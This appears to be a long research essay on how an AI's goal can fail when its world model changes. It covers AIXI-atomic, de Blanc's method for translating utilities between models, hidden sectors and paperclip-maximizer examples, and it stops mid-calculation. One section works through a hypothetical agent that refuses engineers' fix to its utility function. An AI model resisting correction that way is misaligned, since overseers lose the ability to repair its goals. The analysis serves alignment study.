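Tegmark claims in his essay that goals expressed purely in physical quantities, such as energy or the arrangement of particles, are guaranteed to stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent. The diamond maximizer is a problem for this claim, because its goal concerns an arrangement of particles and can fail as badly as a goal about souls.

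### An agent that can believe only in atoms

The clearest example of such a failure is a modified version of AIXI. The original AIXI considers every computer program that could be turning its actions into its sensor readings and rewards. It starts by assigning simpler programs more probability, updates on the readings it receives, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

It is hard to give AIXI a goal about diamonds because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs whose parts aren't labeled with what they represent. The LessWrong tutorial *ontology identification* gives an extreme example. A program might predict AIXI's webcam input by simulating a universe in which a brilliant civilization evolves and sets out to predict that input. To find out how much diamond there was in AIXI's surroundings, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, locate the civilization,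 read its thoughts and find its concept of diamond. Even then, the civilization would need to have already worked out how much diamond there was.

The tutorial next restricts the hypotheses so that a simple rule can be used to interpret all of them. In a hypothetical example, programmers who know about atoms but have not yet discovered nuclei or quantum mechanics build an agent called AIXI-atomic.

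1. Each of its hypotheses is a simulation of a universe of classical atoms, with up to 10¹⁰⁰ particles spread over up to 10⁵⁰ light years. All the simulations represent carbon in the same way, so one rule can count the carbon atoms bonded to four others in any of them.
2. Each simulated universe contains one computer powerful enough to run the agent. A simple function converts the simulated light that reaches its webcam into predicted webcam data.
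3. The agent gives each universe a prior probability and updates it as real data come in.
4. For each possible action, the agent calculates how much diamond each universe would contain over some future period. It assumes that it will continue to update and choose in the same way, and it averages the results by probability.
5. It takes the action with the highest expected amount of diamond.

The classical model of atoms already had known problems around 1900. For instance, classical physics implied that a hot object should give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. In the tutorial, the programmers can patch their simulations with ad hoc rules until the simulations match everything observed so far. The difficulty arises with observations first made after the agent was built.

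Suppose AIXI-atomic runs in our universe and learns the results of experiments on nuclei and quantum effects. It can't conclude, as a physicist would, that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses includes parts of atoms. It has to explain the results with a universe of classical atoms. It could do so by supposing that an enormous computer somewhere in that universe is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's webcam. This hypothesis is much simpler than a universe with a separate exception for each surprising experiment, because the laws of quantum mechanics take far less space to describe than a record of every experiment. The computer's size doesn't count against the hypothesis, since simplicity depends on how long a universe's description is.

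AIXI-atomic would then believe that every gemstone it had seen through its webcam was part of a simulation. Only the universe outside the giant computer would contain the kind of atoms its utility function counts, so it would try to increase the amount of diamond there. The tutorial doesn't predict what actions this would lead to. The agent would have to influence a place it had never observed, through outputs whose effects there it could only guess.

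### Why accurate beliefs do not help

AIXI-atomic seems to go wrong because it holds an absurd belief, but the tutorial also describes an agent that can believe in quarks and behaves the same way. This agent's hypotheses include universes with nuclei and quantum fields, and it comes to believe, correctly, that it almost certainly lives in one. But its utility function still depends on the old kind of carbon atom, which these universes don't contain, so the function returns 0.

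Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove a general version of this result in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* and illustrate it with a coin. A gambler who is certain that the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will a gambler who thinks heads quite possible but who will end up with the same fixed amount on heads whatever she bets, because her bet makes a difference only if the coin lands tails.

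The proof is short. Let *q* be the probability that the world consists of quarks and other quantum matter, and let *c* be the utility that the agent gives to every such world. Let V(*a*) be the expected utility of action *a* if the world consists of classical atoms instead. Then

EU(*a*) = *q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × V(*a*).

The first term and the factor (1 − *q*) are the same for every action. If that factor is greater than zero, the action with the highest expected utility is the one with the highest V(*a*). An agent that gives quark worlds no probability has *q* = 0, which leaves only V(*a*), so it makes the same choice.

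Suppose the agent gives quark worlds a probability of 99.9 per cent and has two plans. Under the first, it turns a mountain of graphite into 1,000 tonnes of what any chemist would call diamond. Under the second, it ignores the graphite and uses all its outputs to try to influence the universe outside the supposed giant computer. If that universe exists, the first plan would by chance add 2 tonnes of diamond to it, and the second would add 5. The table gives the expected scores for three agents that have not rebound their utility functions and one that has.

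| Agent | Convert the graphite | Try to influence the outer universe |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every quark world a utility of 0 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Gives every quark world a utility of 7 | 6.995 | 6.998 |
| Gives quark worlds zero probability | 2 | 5 |
| Counts nuclei with six protons as carbon | 999.002 | 0.005 |

The first three agents all ignore the graphite. They hold different beliefs and assign different numbers, but for each of them the plans differ only in the outer universe.

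Further evidence for quantum mechanics wouldn't change this. Normally an improbable scenario loses its influence on an agent's choices as evidence against it builds up, because the probable scenarios also favour some actions over others. Here the probable scenarios favour no action over another, so the remaining 0.1 per cent determines every choice, and would do so even if it shrank to a billionth.

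If the two plans did not tie exactly in the probable worlds, those worlds could again determine the agent's choice. Suppose the utility function recognized some trace of diamond in quark worlds, and converting the graphite scored 0.01 higher there. That would add 0.00999 to the first plan's expected utility, more than the 0.003 by which the second plan leads. In general, the outer universe determines the choice only if the plans' utilities differ there by more than 999 times as much as in the quark worlds. But AIXI-atomic's hypotheses allow for universes of 10¹⁰⁰ particles, so the difference could be that large. Even if an agent's goal partly survives a change of model, an improbable hypothesis might therefore still determine the agent's behaviour.

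The proof also requires that the agent's actions can't change the probability of the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such an event unriggable. Facts of basic physics probably qualify, since an agent can find out whether quarks exist but can't make them exist. The existence of souls is a less clear case, because a powerful AI might be able to build something that its utility function would count as a soul. How highly the AI valued universes without souls would then matter, because it could affect whether its own universe had them.

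### When there is no number at all

The agent with accurate beliefs can compare its plans only because someone chose to make its utility function return 0 when the function finds no carbon. If the function returned nothing, each plan's sum would include 0.999 times an undefined quantity, so neither plan would have an expected utility.

Moral philosophers have debated a similar problem about people who are unsure which ethical theory is true. In *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, Ross (2006) argues that they should consider how probable each theory is and how much is at stake if it is true. He measures the stakes by how much better the best option is than the average of the others. If a theory holds that no action is better or worse than any other, nothing is at stake, so they should reject it as a basis for action however probable it is. For much the same reason, the quark worlds don't affect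 the agent's calculation.

*The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) replies that Ross's principle leads to circular preferences. It also argues that nihilism, and incomparability more generally, infects reasoning about expected value. A theory on which all actions are equally good adds the same amount to each action's expected value. But if a theory gives the actions no comparable values, assigning it any positive probability can leave their expected values undefined.

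An artificial agent ignores the unfamiliar worlds if they all have the same utility, even when their probability is 99.9 per cent. But if their utility is undefined, a probability of 0.1 per cent is enough to stop the agent from comparing its plans. It would then be unable to act as soon as it took quantum mechanics seriously, long before it accepted the theory.

A version of this choice arises in AIXI. Some of the programs AIXI considers predict its future up to a point and then produce no more output, and no algorithm can filter them all out in advance. The original AIXI adds up rewards, so a future contributes nothing after it breaks off. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to utility functions that don't depend on rewards, so they have to decide how to treat these unfinished histories. One can treat the break as the agent's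 death and give the unfinished history its own utility, or treat it as ignorance about what comes next, which calls for a different decision rule. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that these breaks tend to coincide with a real chance of death.

The decision can change which action is best. In one of their examples, an agent chooses at each step between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2, but each time it chooses the larger reward there is a 50 per cent chance that the history ends. Rewards at the first step count for half their value, those at the second for a quarter, and so on. If missing rewards count as zero, always choosing the smaller reward is worth 1 and always choosing the larger one is worth 2/3. If the agent instead ignores any program that has stopped making predictions and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, always choosing the larger reward is worth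 2, so the agent should do that.

Zero isn't a neutral choice either. If all of an agent's rewards are negative, a future valued at zero is the best it can get, and Wyeth and Hutter mention earlier work in which such agents behave suicidally. These agents can't change the basic laws of physics, but they can bring about the end of the history, so the value that designers give to that end affects what the agents do.

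### An agent that would refuse the repair

Suppose engineers notice that the agent has abandoned its graphite and offer an ordinary translation, updating its utility function to count nuclei with six protons as carbon. The agent judges the offer by its present utility function. If it accepts, it will convert the graphite, and the outer universe, if there is one, will gain 2 tonnes of diamond, compared with 5 tonnes if it refuses. The expected scores are 0.002 for accepting and 0.005 for refusing, so it refuses, for the same reason a paperclip maximizer would refuse to start valuing hidden-sector objects.

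The failure lasts because the second premise of the argument for goal preservation is true of this agent. To avoid it, the designers would have to decide before the agent made the discovery how it should rebind its goal. De Blanc's method and other proposed repairs are attempts to do this. If the utility function is undefined in the new model, the agent's response to the offer depends on how the designers handled missing values.

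The argument's conclusion also holds for an agent that never rebinds its goal, since it never comes to value quarks or anything else it has discovered. But this agent stops caring about every diamond it has made, all of which it could see and weigh, and works instead for objects it can't observe. An observer would naturally think its values had changed. So an agent that never comes to value new objects may still stop working for familiar ones.

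Most discoveries wouldn't have this effect. After the discovery of neutrinos, for example, the probable worlds would still differ in how many diamonds they contain, so the improbable worlds would have little influence unless the stakes in them were enormous. The same goes for a hidden sector that only adds new objects. The danger arises if the physics that reveals the hidden sector also changes how the agent represents carbon.

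AIXI-atomic may also be too artificial an example to show much about other agents. In a comment on Arbital's diamond article, one reader objected that the example tempts people to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it, which he thought an obvious dead end even for an agent that cared only about diamonds. He argued that a better-designed agent would learn from its percepts what a word such as "programmer" refers to. When it learned new physics, it could repeat that process, or its beliefs about what the word referred to would adjust along with its beliefs about physics. The reader agreed that getting an agent to care about things in the outside world is a real problem, but found this a strange way to describe it.

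The bizarre behaviour does come from tying a goal to one way of representing the world, as the objection claims, and an agent that learned its concepts might never behave like this. But its designers would have to give it, from the start, a goal that refers to whatever the learned concept picks out, because an agent like AIXI-atomic would assign no benefit to acquiring such a goal later.

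## Translating a utility function from one model to another

De Blanc's method rebinds an agent's goal before the agent is turned on and can refuse. Programmers choose one model they understand and assign utilities to its states by hand. A program then transfers those utilities to every other model the agent might adopt. Nobody has to interpret the states of the other models, because the program only compares the models' predictions about the effects of actions and about the agent's percepts.

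### Two models and the maps between them

The method applies to finite state models, which have a finite list of states that the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives a percept. For each action *x*, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state given the current one. A matrix A gives the probability of each percept given the new state. The old model has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both models use the same actions and percepts, since de Blanc treats these as fixed properties of the agent's body.

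The program looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones. The map can be uncertain, giving each new state *t* a probability distribution over old states *s*. The translated utility is the average

U₁(*t*) = Σ φ(*s* | *t*) × U₀(*s*).

If a new state corresponds half to an old state worth 0 and half to one worth 10, it is worth 5.

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. It should match the models exactly if they have the same structure, and almost exactly if their structures are nearly the same. He expects the old and new models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

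To measure how well a map does this, he adds a second map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ though it needn't be a true inverse. One can then predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, predicting the result there, and translating it back. This prediction should be nearly the same as the one made directly in the new model, and the same should hold in the other direction. The maps should also preserve predictions about percepts.

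The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p* is the true distribution and *q* an approximation to it, the divergence is

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*i*) × log(*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*)).

It is zero if the two agree and infinite if *q* rules out something that *p* allows. The program adds up the divergences for all the states and chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

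(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each percept term, which gives the matrices the wrong sizes to multiply. The version above follows the paper's prose.)

### A corridor with a fifth square

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, but it then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc thinks it should still go to the right end, or perhaps, "stretching plausibility a bit", stand one step short of it because the corridor is longer than expected.

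His program started from random maps and improved them by hill climbing, making small changes that reduced the total. It found several local optima, maps that no small change would improve. The best of ten runs gave the following φ.

| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
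| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The return map, φ⁻¹, was less tidy.

| Old square | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.715 | 0.270 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1. The translated ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent goes to the right end. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3, with the extra square valued halfway between its neighbours.

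When translated to the new model and back, the old squares return to themselves with a probability of at least 0.85, which fits De Blanc's observation that the round trip nearly recovers a state. The observation overstates the recovery of the new squares, because the middle one returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276. Translation also makes predictions less accurate. In the new model, a move left from square 4 always leads to square 3, but predicting the move through the old model gives square 3 a probability of 0.270 and favours square 2. The goal is preserved despite these errors because it concerns an end of the corridor, which the agent can recognize by sight and by being unable to go further.

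De Blanc concedes that the method is ad hoc and doesn't scale, and leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if a model is continuous. AIXI-atomic would have needed a translation from classical atoms to quantum fields, which raises several of these problems at once.

### A hidden factor

De Blanc doesn't discuss hidden sectors. The derivation that follows extends his idea to them and is not in his paper.

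Let each state of the new model be a pair (*s*, *n*), where *s* is a state of the old model and *n* is the state of the hidden sector. Suppose that the two parts change independently, that actions affect only *s*, and that percepts depend only on *s*. Then

P(*s*′, *n*′ | *s*, *n*, *x*) = T₀ˣ(*s*′ | *s*) × H(*n*′ | *n*),

where H describes how the hidden sector changes by itself. Now let φ send (*s*, *n*) to *s*. To find what the new model predicts about *s*′, we add up the probabilities for every possible *n*′. Those of the hidden sector add up to one, which leaves T₀ˣ(*s*′ | *s*), the old model's own prediction. The map therefore preserves the effects of every action exactly, and it also preserves the percepts. The translated utility is

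U₁(*s*, *n*) = U(*s*),

which doesn't vary with *n*. The agent is indifferent between two worlds that differ only in the hidden sector.

The derivation uses a one-way test that requires translating and then predicting to give the same result as predicting and then translating. Research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, uses the same test. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) gives Ravindran and Barto's definition of a homomorphism as a map from a detailed decision problem onto a simpler one that preserves rewards and the effects of actions. An optimal policy for the simpler problem yields an optimal policy for the detailed one. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that such a map preserves the value of every policy defined on the simpler problem, not only the optimal one. Both papers assume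 that both problems already have rewards, but an agent that has just changed its model has no utilities for the new states. If U(*s*) supplies them, the theorem applies, and the plan that was best before the discovery is still best after it.

De Blanc's full quantity is stricter, and it isn't zero for this map. The old model can't represent *n*, so mapping into it and back loses information about the hidden sector. The full quantity can even be lower for a map to the hidden factor if that factor is easier to predict and neither actions nor percepts distinguish the two. The one-way test is therefore better for hidden sectors.

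An agent can value things it can't control. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) assumes that the parts of the world beyond an agent's influence don't affect its reward, but *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) points out that they often do. Suppose an agent's utility had always been U(*s*) + V(*n*), where V(*n*) is the value it placed on the hidden sector. A theorem in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) implies that, while *n* was out of reach, this agent would have done well to act exactly like one with utility U(*s*). Past behaviour therefore can't show which of the two utility functions an agent has. De Blanc's method gives U(*s*) because it only carries over the utilities written for the old model.

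The agent also could not discover a perfectly independent factor, except as a consequence of a theory it accepted on other grounds, so in practice discovery requires some connection. If the agent learns to affect the hidden sector, but nothing there affects the old part of the world or the percepts, the map to *s* remains exact. But if hidden-sector objects make paperclips easier to produce, the old model's predictions are wrong and the map is only approximate. The new model still contains paperclips, and an agent that kept track of them could go on counting them. De Blanc's program ignores the names of states, so it would have to identify the paperclips again from their behavior.

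### Two lamps and one switch

The hidden sector may contain a copy of the thing the agent values. For example, an agent might want a particular lamp to be lit. It can't see the lamp, but each minute it can either press a switch, which toggles the lamp, or wait. If it waits, a lit lamp goes out with probability 0.1 and an unlit lamp stays unlit. The agent then discovers a second lamp of the same make in a sealed room.

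Suppose first that the switch isn't connected to the second lamp, which nobody can turn on and which, when lit, goes out with a probability of 0.1 each minute. The program can't map the old lamp to this one. Under the old model, pressing the switch turns off a lit lamp, but the second lamp stays lit with a probability of 0.9. Applying the one-way test to all four combinations of lit and unlit lamps shows that only the map to the original lamp passes, even if uncertain maps are allowed.

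Now suppose that the switch works both lamps, and that each can go out independently while the agent waits. Both maps pass the test exactly. So does any blend of them, which gives the translated utility

*w* × U(*s*) + (1 − *w*) × U(*n*), with *w* between 0 and 1.

Only these maps pass, and they can lead to different actions. If the original lamp is unlit and the second lamp is lit, the expected utilities one minute later are as follows.

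| Translation | Press the switch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Original lamp (*w* = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Second lamp (*w* = 0) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Even blend (*w* = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.45 |

If the agent had a window onto the original lamp, it would see darkness when only the second lamp was lit, but a map to the second lamp would predict light. Only *w* = 1 would then pass the test for percepts.

So either kind of interaction can identify the old object, and by definition the agent had neither with a hidden sector before discovering it. The two lamps are equally alike in both cases, so the wiring determines whether there is ambiguity. If the agent later gets a separate switch for the second lamp, there is none, because the first switch still affects only the original lamp.

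In a related case from *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) puts de Blanc's agent on a grid of four rows, where it can still move only left and right. The goal of reaching the right end is clear as long as every row has four squares. But if the top row has a fifth square and the agent is in the second row, it can't reach the square furthest to the right, and Pärnpuu finds it unclear what the agent would do. The one-way test suggests that the agent should go to the right end of its own row, because each square there behaves exactly like a square of the old corridor.

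Some useless maps also pass the one-way test. Suppose lamps are reliable and change only when somebody presses the switch. If a lamp is equally likely to be lit or unlit, it will still be equally likely to be either after a press or a wait. A map that sends every state of the new model to this fifty-fifty distribution therefore preserves the effects of both actions perfectly. But it also gives every state a utility of one half, so the agent no longer cares what happens.

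If the agent can see whether the lamp is lit, its percepts exclude a map that gives every state the same distribution. The definition of a homomorphism also excludes it, because a homomorphism must reach every old state. De Blanc's return trip penalizes the map because nobody can recover "lit" from a distribution that is the same for every state. For two reliable lamps on one switch and an agent that sees neither, his full quantity is 8 bits for a map to either lamp and 20 bits for the map to fifty-fifty. The corridor has no such map, because no distribution over its squares stays the same under both a move left and a move right.

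The return trip doesn't rule out a map that swaps lit and unlit. Reliable lamps behave the same way when the two states are swapped, so this map also scores 8 bits, and it would leave the agent trying to keep the lamp off. The program can't detect the error because de Blanc's first requirement is that the names of states shouldn't matter. If only a label distinguishes success from failure in the models, comparing their structure can't preserve the goal.

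### Why a good map may not exist

Philosophers of science study a similar problem when they ask how an older theory reduces to a newer one. In Ernest Nagel's classic account, bridge laws connect the terms of the two theories, such as a law relating temperature to the motion of molecules. De Blanc's φ serves the same purpose as a set of bridge laws. Pärnpuu uses this literature to sort ontology shifts by difficulty, and regards cases with bridge laws as the easiest.

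Harder cases involve multiple realizability, where many different physical states amount to the same higher-level state. Humans and chimpanzees can both feel pain, though their brains differ. In principle, φ can map any number of brain states to the one old state "pain". But there may be no short rule that picks out the right brain states, and the return map has to spread "pain" over all of them. Pärnpuu suggests that an agent could look for similarities in behaviour, but warns that this can mislead it about minds. De Blanc's method carries the same risk because it identifies a state entirely by what leads to it, what follows from it and what the agent perceives. A machine that acted hurt in every circumstance might map to "pain" whether or not it felt anything.

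Incommensurability is the hardest case on Pärnpuu's list. Paul Feyerabend argued that when one very general theory replaces another, its concepts may have no logical relation to the old ones, even though both theories fit the same observations. Newtonian mass is an example. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), Hartry Field held that the Newtonians' word "mass" partially refers to both relativistic mass and what physicists now call proper mass, without definitely referring to either. The two differ by about five parts in a billion at the Earth's orbital speed, but at 60 per cent of the speed of light, an object with a proper mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. A machine built to collect as much mass as possible in its laboratory would therefore have a reason to accelerate its stock if "mass" were translated as relativistic mass,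 but not if it were translated as proper mass.

An agent in this position may still have excellent reasons to accept the new theory. *Meta-Incommensurability* points out that one can compare incommensurable theories, for example by how well they predict clearly defined phenomena. But better predictions don't show how to translate the agent's utility function into the new theory. The new model may even contain nothing that fits the goal, a possibility *Model-based Utility Functions* also raises.

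*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee a translation. They apply to two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. The first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's if each part of the world alone is enough to work out the first variable's value, and if, once that value is known, neither part gives any further information about the other. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium roughly meets both conditions, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature and the details of distant chunks are otherwise unrelated.

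The proof uses the fact that anything that can be worked out from either part alone is information the two parts share. The second agent's variable must contain all of this shared information to explain how the parts are related. The second condition is also necessary, because the second agent could use a complete description of one part as its hidden variable, and a quantity that can't be worked out from that part alone might then not translate. Wentworth and Lorell show that approximate conditions still give an approximate guarantee.

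De Blanc's agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature is therefore fairly well placed to translate its goal, provided its new theory still explains what different parts of the gas have in common. An agent that cares about something that leaves no trace in its surroundings has no such guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell note that even when the guarantee holds, someone still has to work out which words refer to which variables.

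### Choosing between equally good maps

If several maps fit, one could prefer the one that treats similar objects alike. With two lamps on one switch, this means the even blend, since the models give no reason to prefer either lamp. The agent would then value each lamp half as much as it valued the original. De Blanc's quantity instead favours a single lamp. For the reliable lamps, it is about 13.5 bits for the even blend and 8 for either lamp alone, because the blend makes old states harder to recover. Since it is the same for both lamps, it can't determine which one to choose.

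Simplicity doesn't help with the lamps either, since "the first lamp is lit" and "the second lamp is lit" are equally short. It is more useful against invented values for the hidden sector. Under the condition in *Extension & Universality*, an extended utility function should keep its old values for the old parts of an ontology. This still allows U(*s*) + V(*n*) for any V that is zero when the hidden sector is in its ordinary state, but U(*s*) is simpler than all of these. Symmetry is another reason to leave V out, because for every V that favours some hidden-sector object, −V opposes it equally strongly, and the old goal gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

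The agent might also have preferences about the form of its utility function. Suppose an old model divides a line into ten stretches worth 0 to 9, and a new model divides each stretch into ten positions, numbered 0 to 99 in total. If every position takes the value of its stretch, an agent that wanted to reach the end of the line has no reason to go from position 90 to position 99. An agent that prefers smooth utility functions could instead give position *x* a value of (*x* − 4.5)/10, which keeps the average for each stretch at its old value and increases utility with every step toward the end.

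Someone has to supply these further preferences, and different reasonable choices can lead to different results. For example, an agent may prefer a sure amount of a familiar resource to a gamble with the same average payoff. When it discovers a second resource that it has some reason to want, its old utility function may not determine whether to be cautious about that one too. Designers could tell it to treat similar resources alike, but what counts as similar depends on the model, and a later discovery might require another translation.

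Pärnpuu proposes a more practical test for cases where an agent's surroundings change but the terms of its goal don't. The test is to simulate the goal under the old and new models and keep the model with the higher success rate. This seems reasonable when both models measure success in the same way, as when a language program learns to use punctuation and its text becomes more like human writing. It would be a bad way to choose between translations of a goal, because it would favour the one that is easiest to achieve.

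### Whether there was one goal to translate

One objection is that a goal with several acceptable translations never expressed a single preference. *How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* gives the example of a machine that maximizes diamonds made of carbon-12 and has never encountered carbon-13. It argues that there is no answer to what the machine should do with carbon-13, because preferences in one model don't tell an agent what to prefer in another. On this view, it is a mistake to ask which lamp the agent "really" wanted.

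The philosopher David Lewis's theory of scientific terms leads to a similar conclusion. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he proposes that a new theory's terms name whatever things play the roles the theory describes. If nothing comes close to playing the role of phlogiston, "phlogiston" names nothing. If two sets of things play the roles equally well, Lewis says the terms again name nothing, since any choice would be arbitrary. By that standard, if an agent's goal concerned "the lamp worked by this switch" and the agent found that the switch worked two lamps, the phrase would name neither.

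Lewis did not expect this to happen often, because scientists can reasonably hope that only one set of things fits a good theory. The roles also include relations to things people could already talk about before the theory, and the terms for those things keep their meanings. In the lamp example, actions and percepts likewise keep their meanings. *Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau, 1996) argues that although definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, it is normally still settled what the terms refer to.

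Any remaining ambiguity is usually partial. With two lamps on one switch, every acceptable translation ranks both lamps lit above both unlit. The translations disagree only about states in which one lamp is lit and the other isn't. The old goal therefore settles the first comparison and leaves others open, much as Field said that "mass" partially referred to two quantities. The goal may also have had gaps before the discovery. *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* argues that human utility functions seem only partly defined even in the everyday picture of the world they belong to.

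An agent with other purposes may be able to use them to fill some of the gaps. *How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* observes that if the machine makes diamonds for a wedding ring, or to earn money for a company, that larger goal can settle whether carbon-13 will do. Similarly, if the agent wanted the lamp lit so that somebody could read, it should light the one beside the reader. An agent that cares only about the lamp has no such purpose, so its designers would have to give it a rule for the unsettled cases.

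This reply helps less with hidden sectors than it may seem to, because it treats a comparison as settled when all acceptable translations agree, and the result depends on which translations are acceptable. If translations must follow from a map that preserves actions and percepts, an independent hidden sector has no value of its own, and the paperclip maximizer still prefers 1,000 paperclips to 200 paperclips plus 200 hidden-sector objects. But a critic might accept any utility function that agrees with the agent's old choices. U(*s*) + V(*n*) reverses that preference for some choices of V, so the comparison would no longer be settled. To exclude those functions, one has to hold that an agent shouldn't acquire a value that its old goal gives it no reason to have.

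## When new objects might count as more of what the agent values

An agent's old goal gives it a reason to value new objects if they are instances of what it already values. The third premise of the argument for goal preservation assumes that they aren't. If a paperclip maximizer finds something similar to a paperclip in a hidden sector, someone has to decide whether it counts as a paperclip, and therefore whether the assumption is true.

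### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

A diamond maximizer that learns about neutrons will find that there is more than one kind of carbon. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons, which make it heavier, but it forms the same chemical bonds. The machine's old rule took no account of neutrons. The machine could now count every nucleus with six protons, or only those that also have six neutrons. Both rules count nearly all the carbon in the world. But nitrogen can turn into carbon-14 when its nuclei absorb neutrons, so only the first rule gives the machine a reason to make carbon-14 from nitrogen and turn it into diamond.

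Arbital compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how to value a creature that has only some of them. A chimpanzee's brain is built much like a human's but has a smaller frontal cortex. Chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, but they don't have recursive language, in which speakers can nest one phrase inside another. People who accept all these facts may still disagree about whether to care about chimpanzees as they care about persons.

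Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain areas and abilities takes a position in that disagreement. A definition that requires recursive language excludes chimpanzees, one that requires only planning and empathy includes them, and one that gives them partial weight is also an answer to the moral question. The old category could leave the case open because it treated persons as wholes. A definition precise enough for a utility function has to assign chimpanzees a value, even if its author only meant to update the vocabulary and never thought about chimpanzees.

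The same applies to objects that nobody has encountered yet. Suppose the hidden sector contains a material that the paperclip maximizer can bend into small clips that hold together sheets of another hidden-sector material. These clips count as paperclips if the machine's designers defined a paperclip as a bent object that holds thin sheets together, but not if they defined it as a bent piece of steel wire. Physicists could establish what the clips are like, but whether the third premise is true depends on which definition the designers used.

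A machine that counts the new clips as paperclips will make them for their own sake, but this extends what it values rather than replacing it, because it values the new clips as paperclips.

According to Arbital, a simple rule probably won't settle such cases, because people need to weigh so many considerations to decide about chimpanzees. It suggests first working out how to carry a goal over to the clear cases, such as carbon-12, and how an agent could recognize the doubtful ones and ask about them.

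### Who owns the air above a field

When people gain access to a new domain, they sometimes have to decide how far an old category extends into it. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives an example from American law. Landowners traditionally controlled their land and everything above it, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Nobody needed to set a limit until the invention of the aeroplane, when the old definition would have made every flight across the country a trespass on countless properties. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the new definition seemed right because it hardly weakened landowners' position and made new kinds of travel possible.

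Landowners kept some rights to the air above their land. In *United States v. Causby*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated only the air above the minimum safe altitude of flight as a public highway. It held that flights appropriate the land below if they are low and frequent enough to interfere directly with its use. According to an extract from the opinion published by Oxford University Press (2013), a landowner owns at least as much of the space above the ground as he can use in connection with the land, even if he hasn't built anything there. The Court compared the planes to an elevated railway at the same height, which would clearly have taken part of the property.

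Both parts of the ruling served interests people already had. Landowners wanted to use their land undisturbed, and other people wanted to travel. Nobody had to start valuing the upper air for its own sake. The old rule's literal wording covered the upper air, but the Court narrowed the rule because the reasons for it didn't extend that far.

This example is modest evidence about how a single agent would respond to a hidden sector. People could always see the sky, and a court settling a dispute between parties with different interests isn't applying a single utility function. Sotala also offers his explanation of the decision as an intuition, not a historical finding. He uses the example to criticize theories that treat preferences as black boxes. If we know that people preferred ownership to extend indefinitely upwards but not why, we can't predict which limits they would accept.

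de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls a broader version of this the value generalization problem. People care about far more than their actions can show, so a machine that learns human values from behaviour has to predict the rest from a limited sample. He argues that it can do so because human values have a rational structure, which allows it to infer some of them from others. For example, someone who knew why people wanted to own land might have predicted what they would think of aeroplanes. A paperclip maximizer offers much less to work with, because it has no further reason for wanting paperclips.

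### A one per cent chance of a billion paperclips

The designers of a paperclip maximizer might tell it to make paperclips in whatever sense they intended, and leave it to work out what they meant. It could then be unsure whether hidden-sector paperclips count. This uncertainty wouldn't arise for a machine whose utility function counts bent steel wires.

Suppose the machine again has 1,000 units of energy, enough for 1,000 ordinary paperclips. This time, it could use 800 units to make a billion clips in the hidden sector and the other 200 to make 200 ordinary paperclips. The machine assigns a probability of 1 per cent to the wide reading of its goal, on which hidden-sector clips count as paperclips, and 99 per cent to the narrow reading, on which they don't.

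If it stays with ordinary paperclips, it will have 1,000 on either reading. If it turns to the hidden sector, the expected number is

0.01 × 1,000,000,200 + 0.99 × 200 = 10,000,200.

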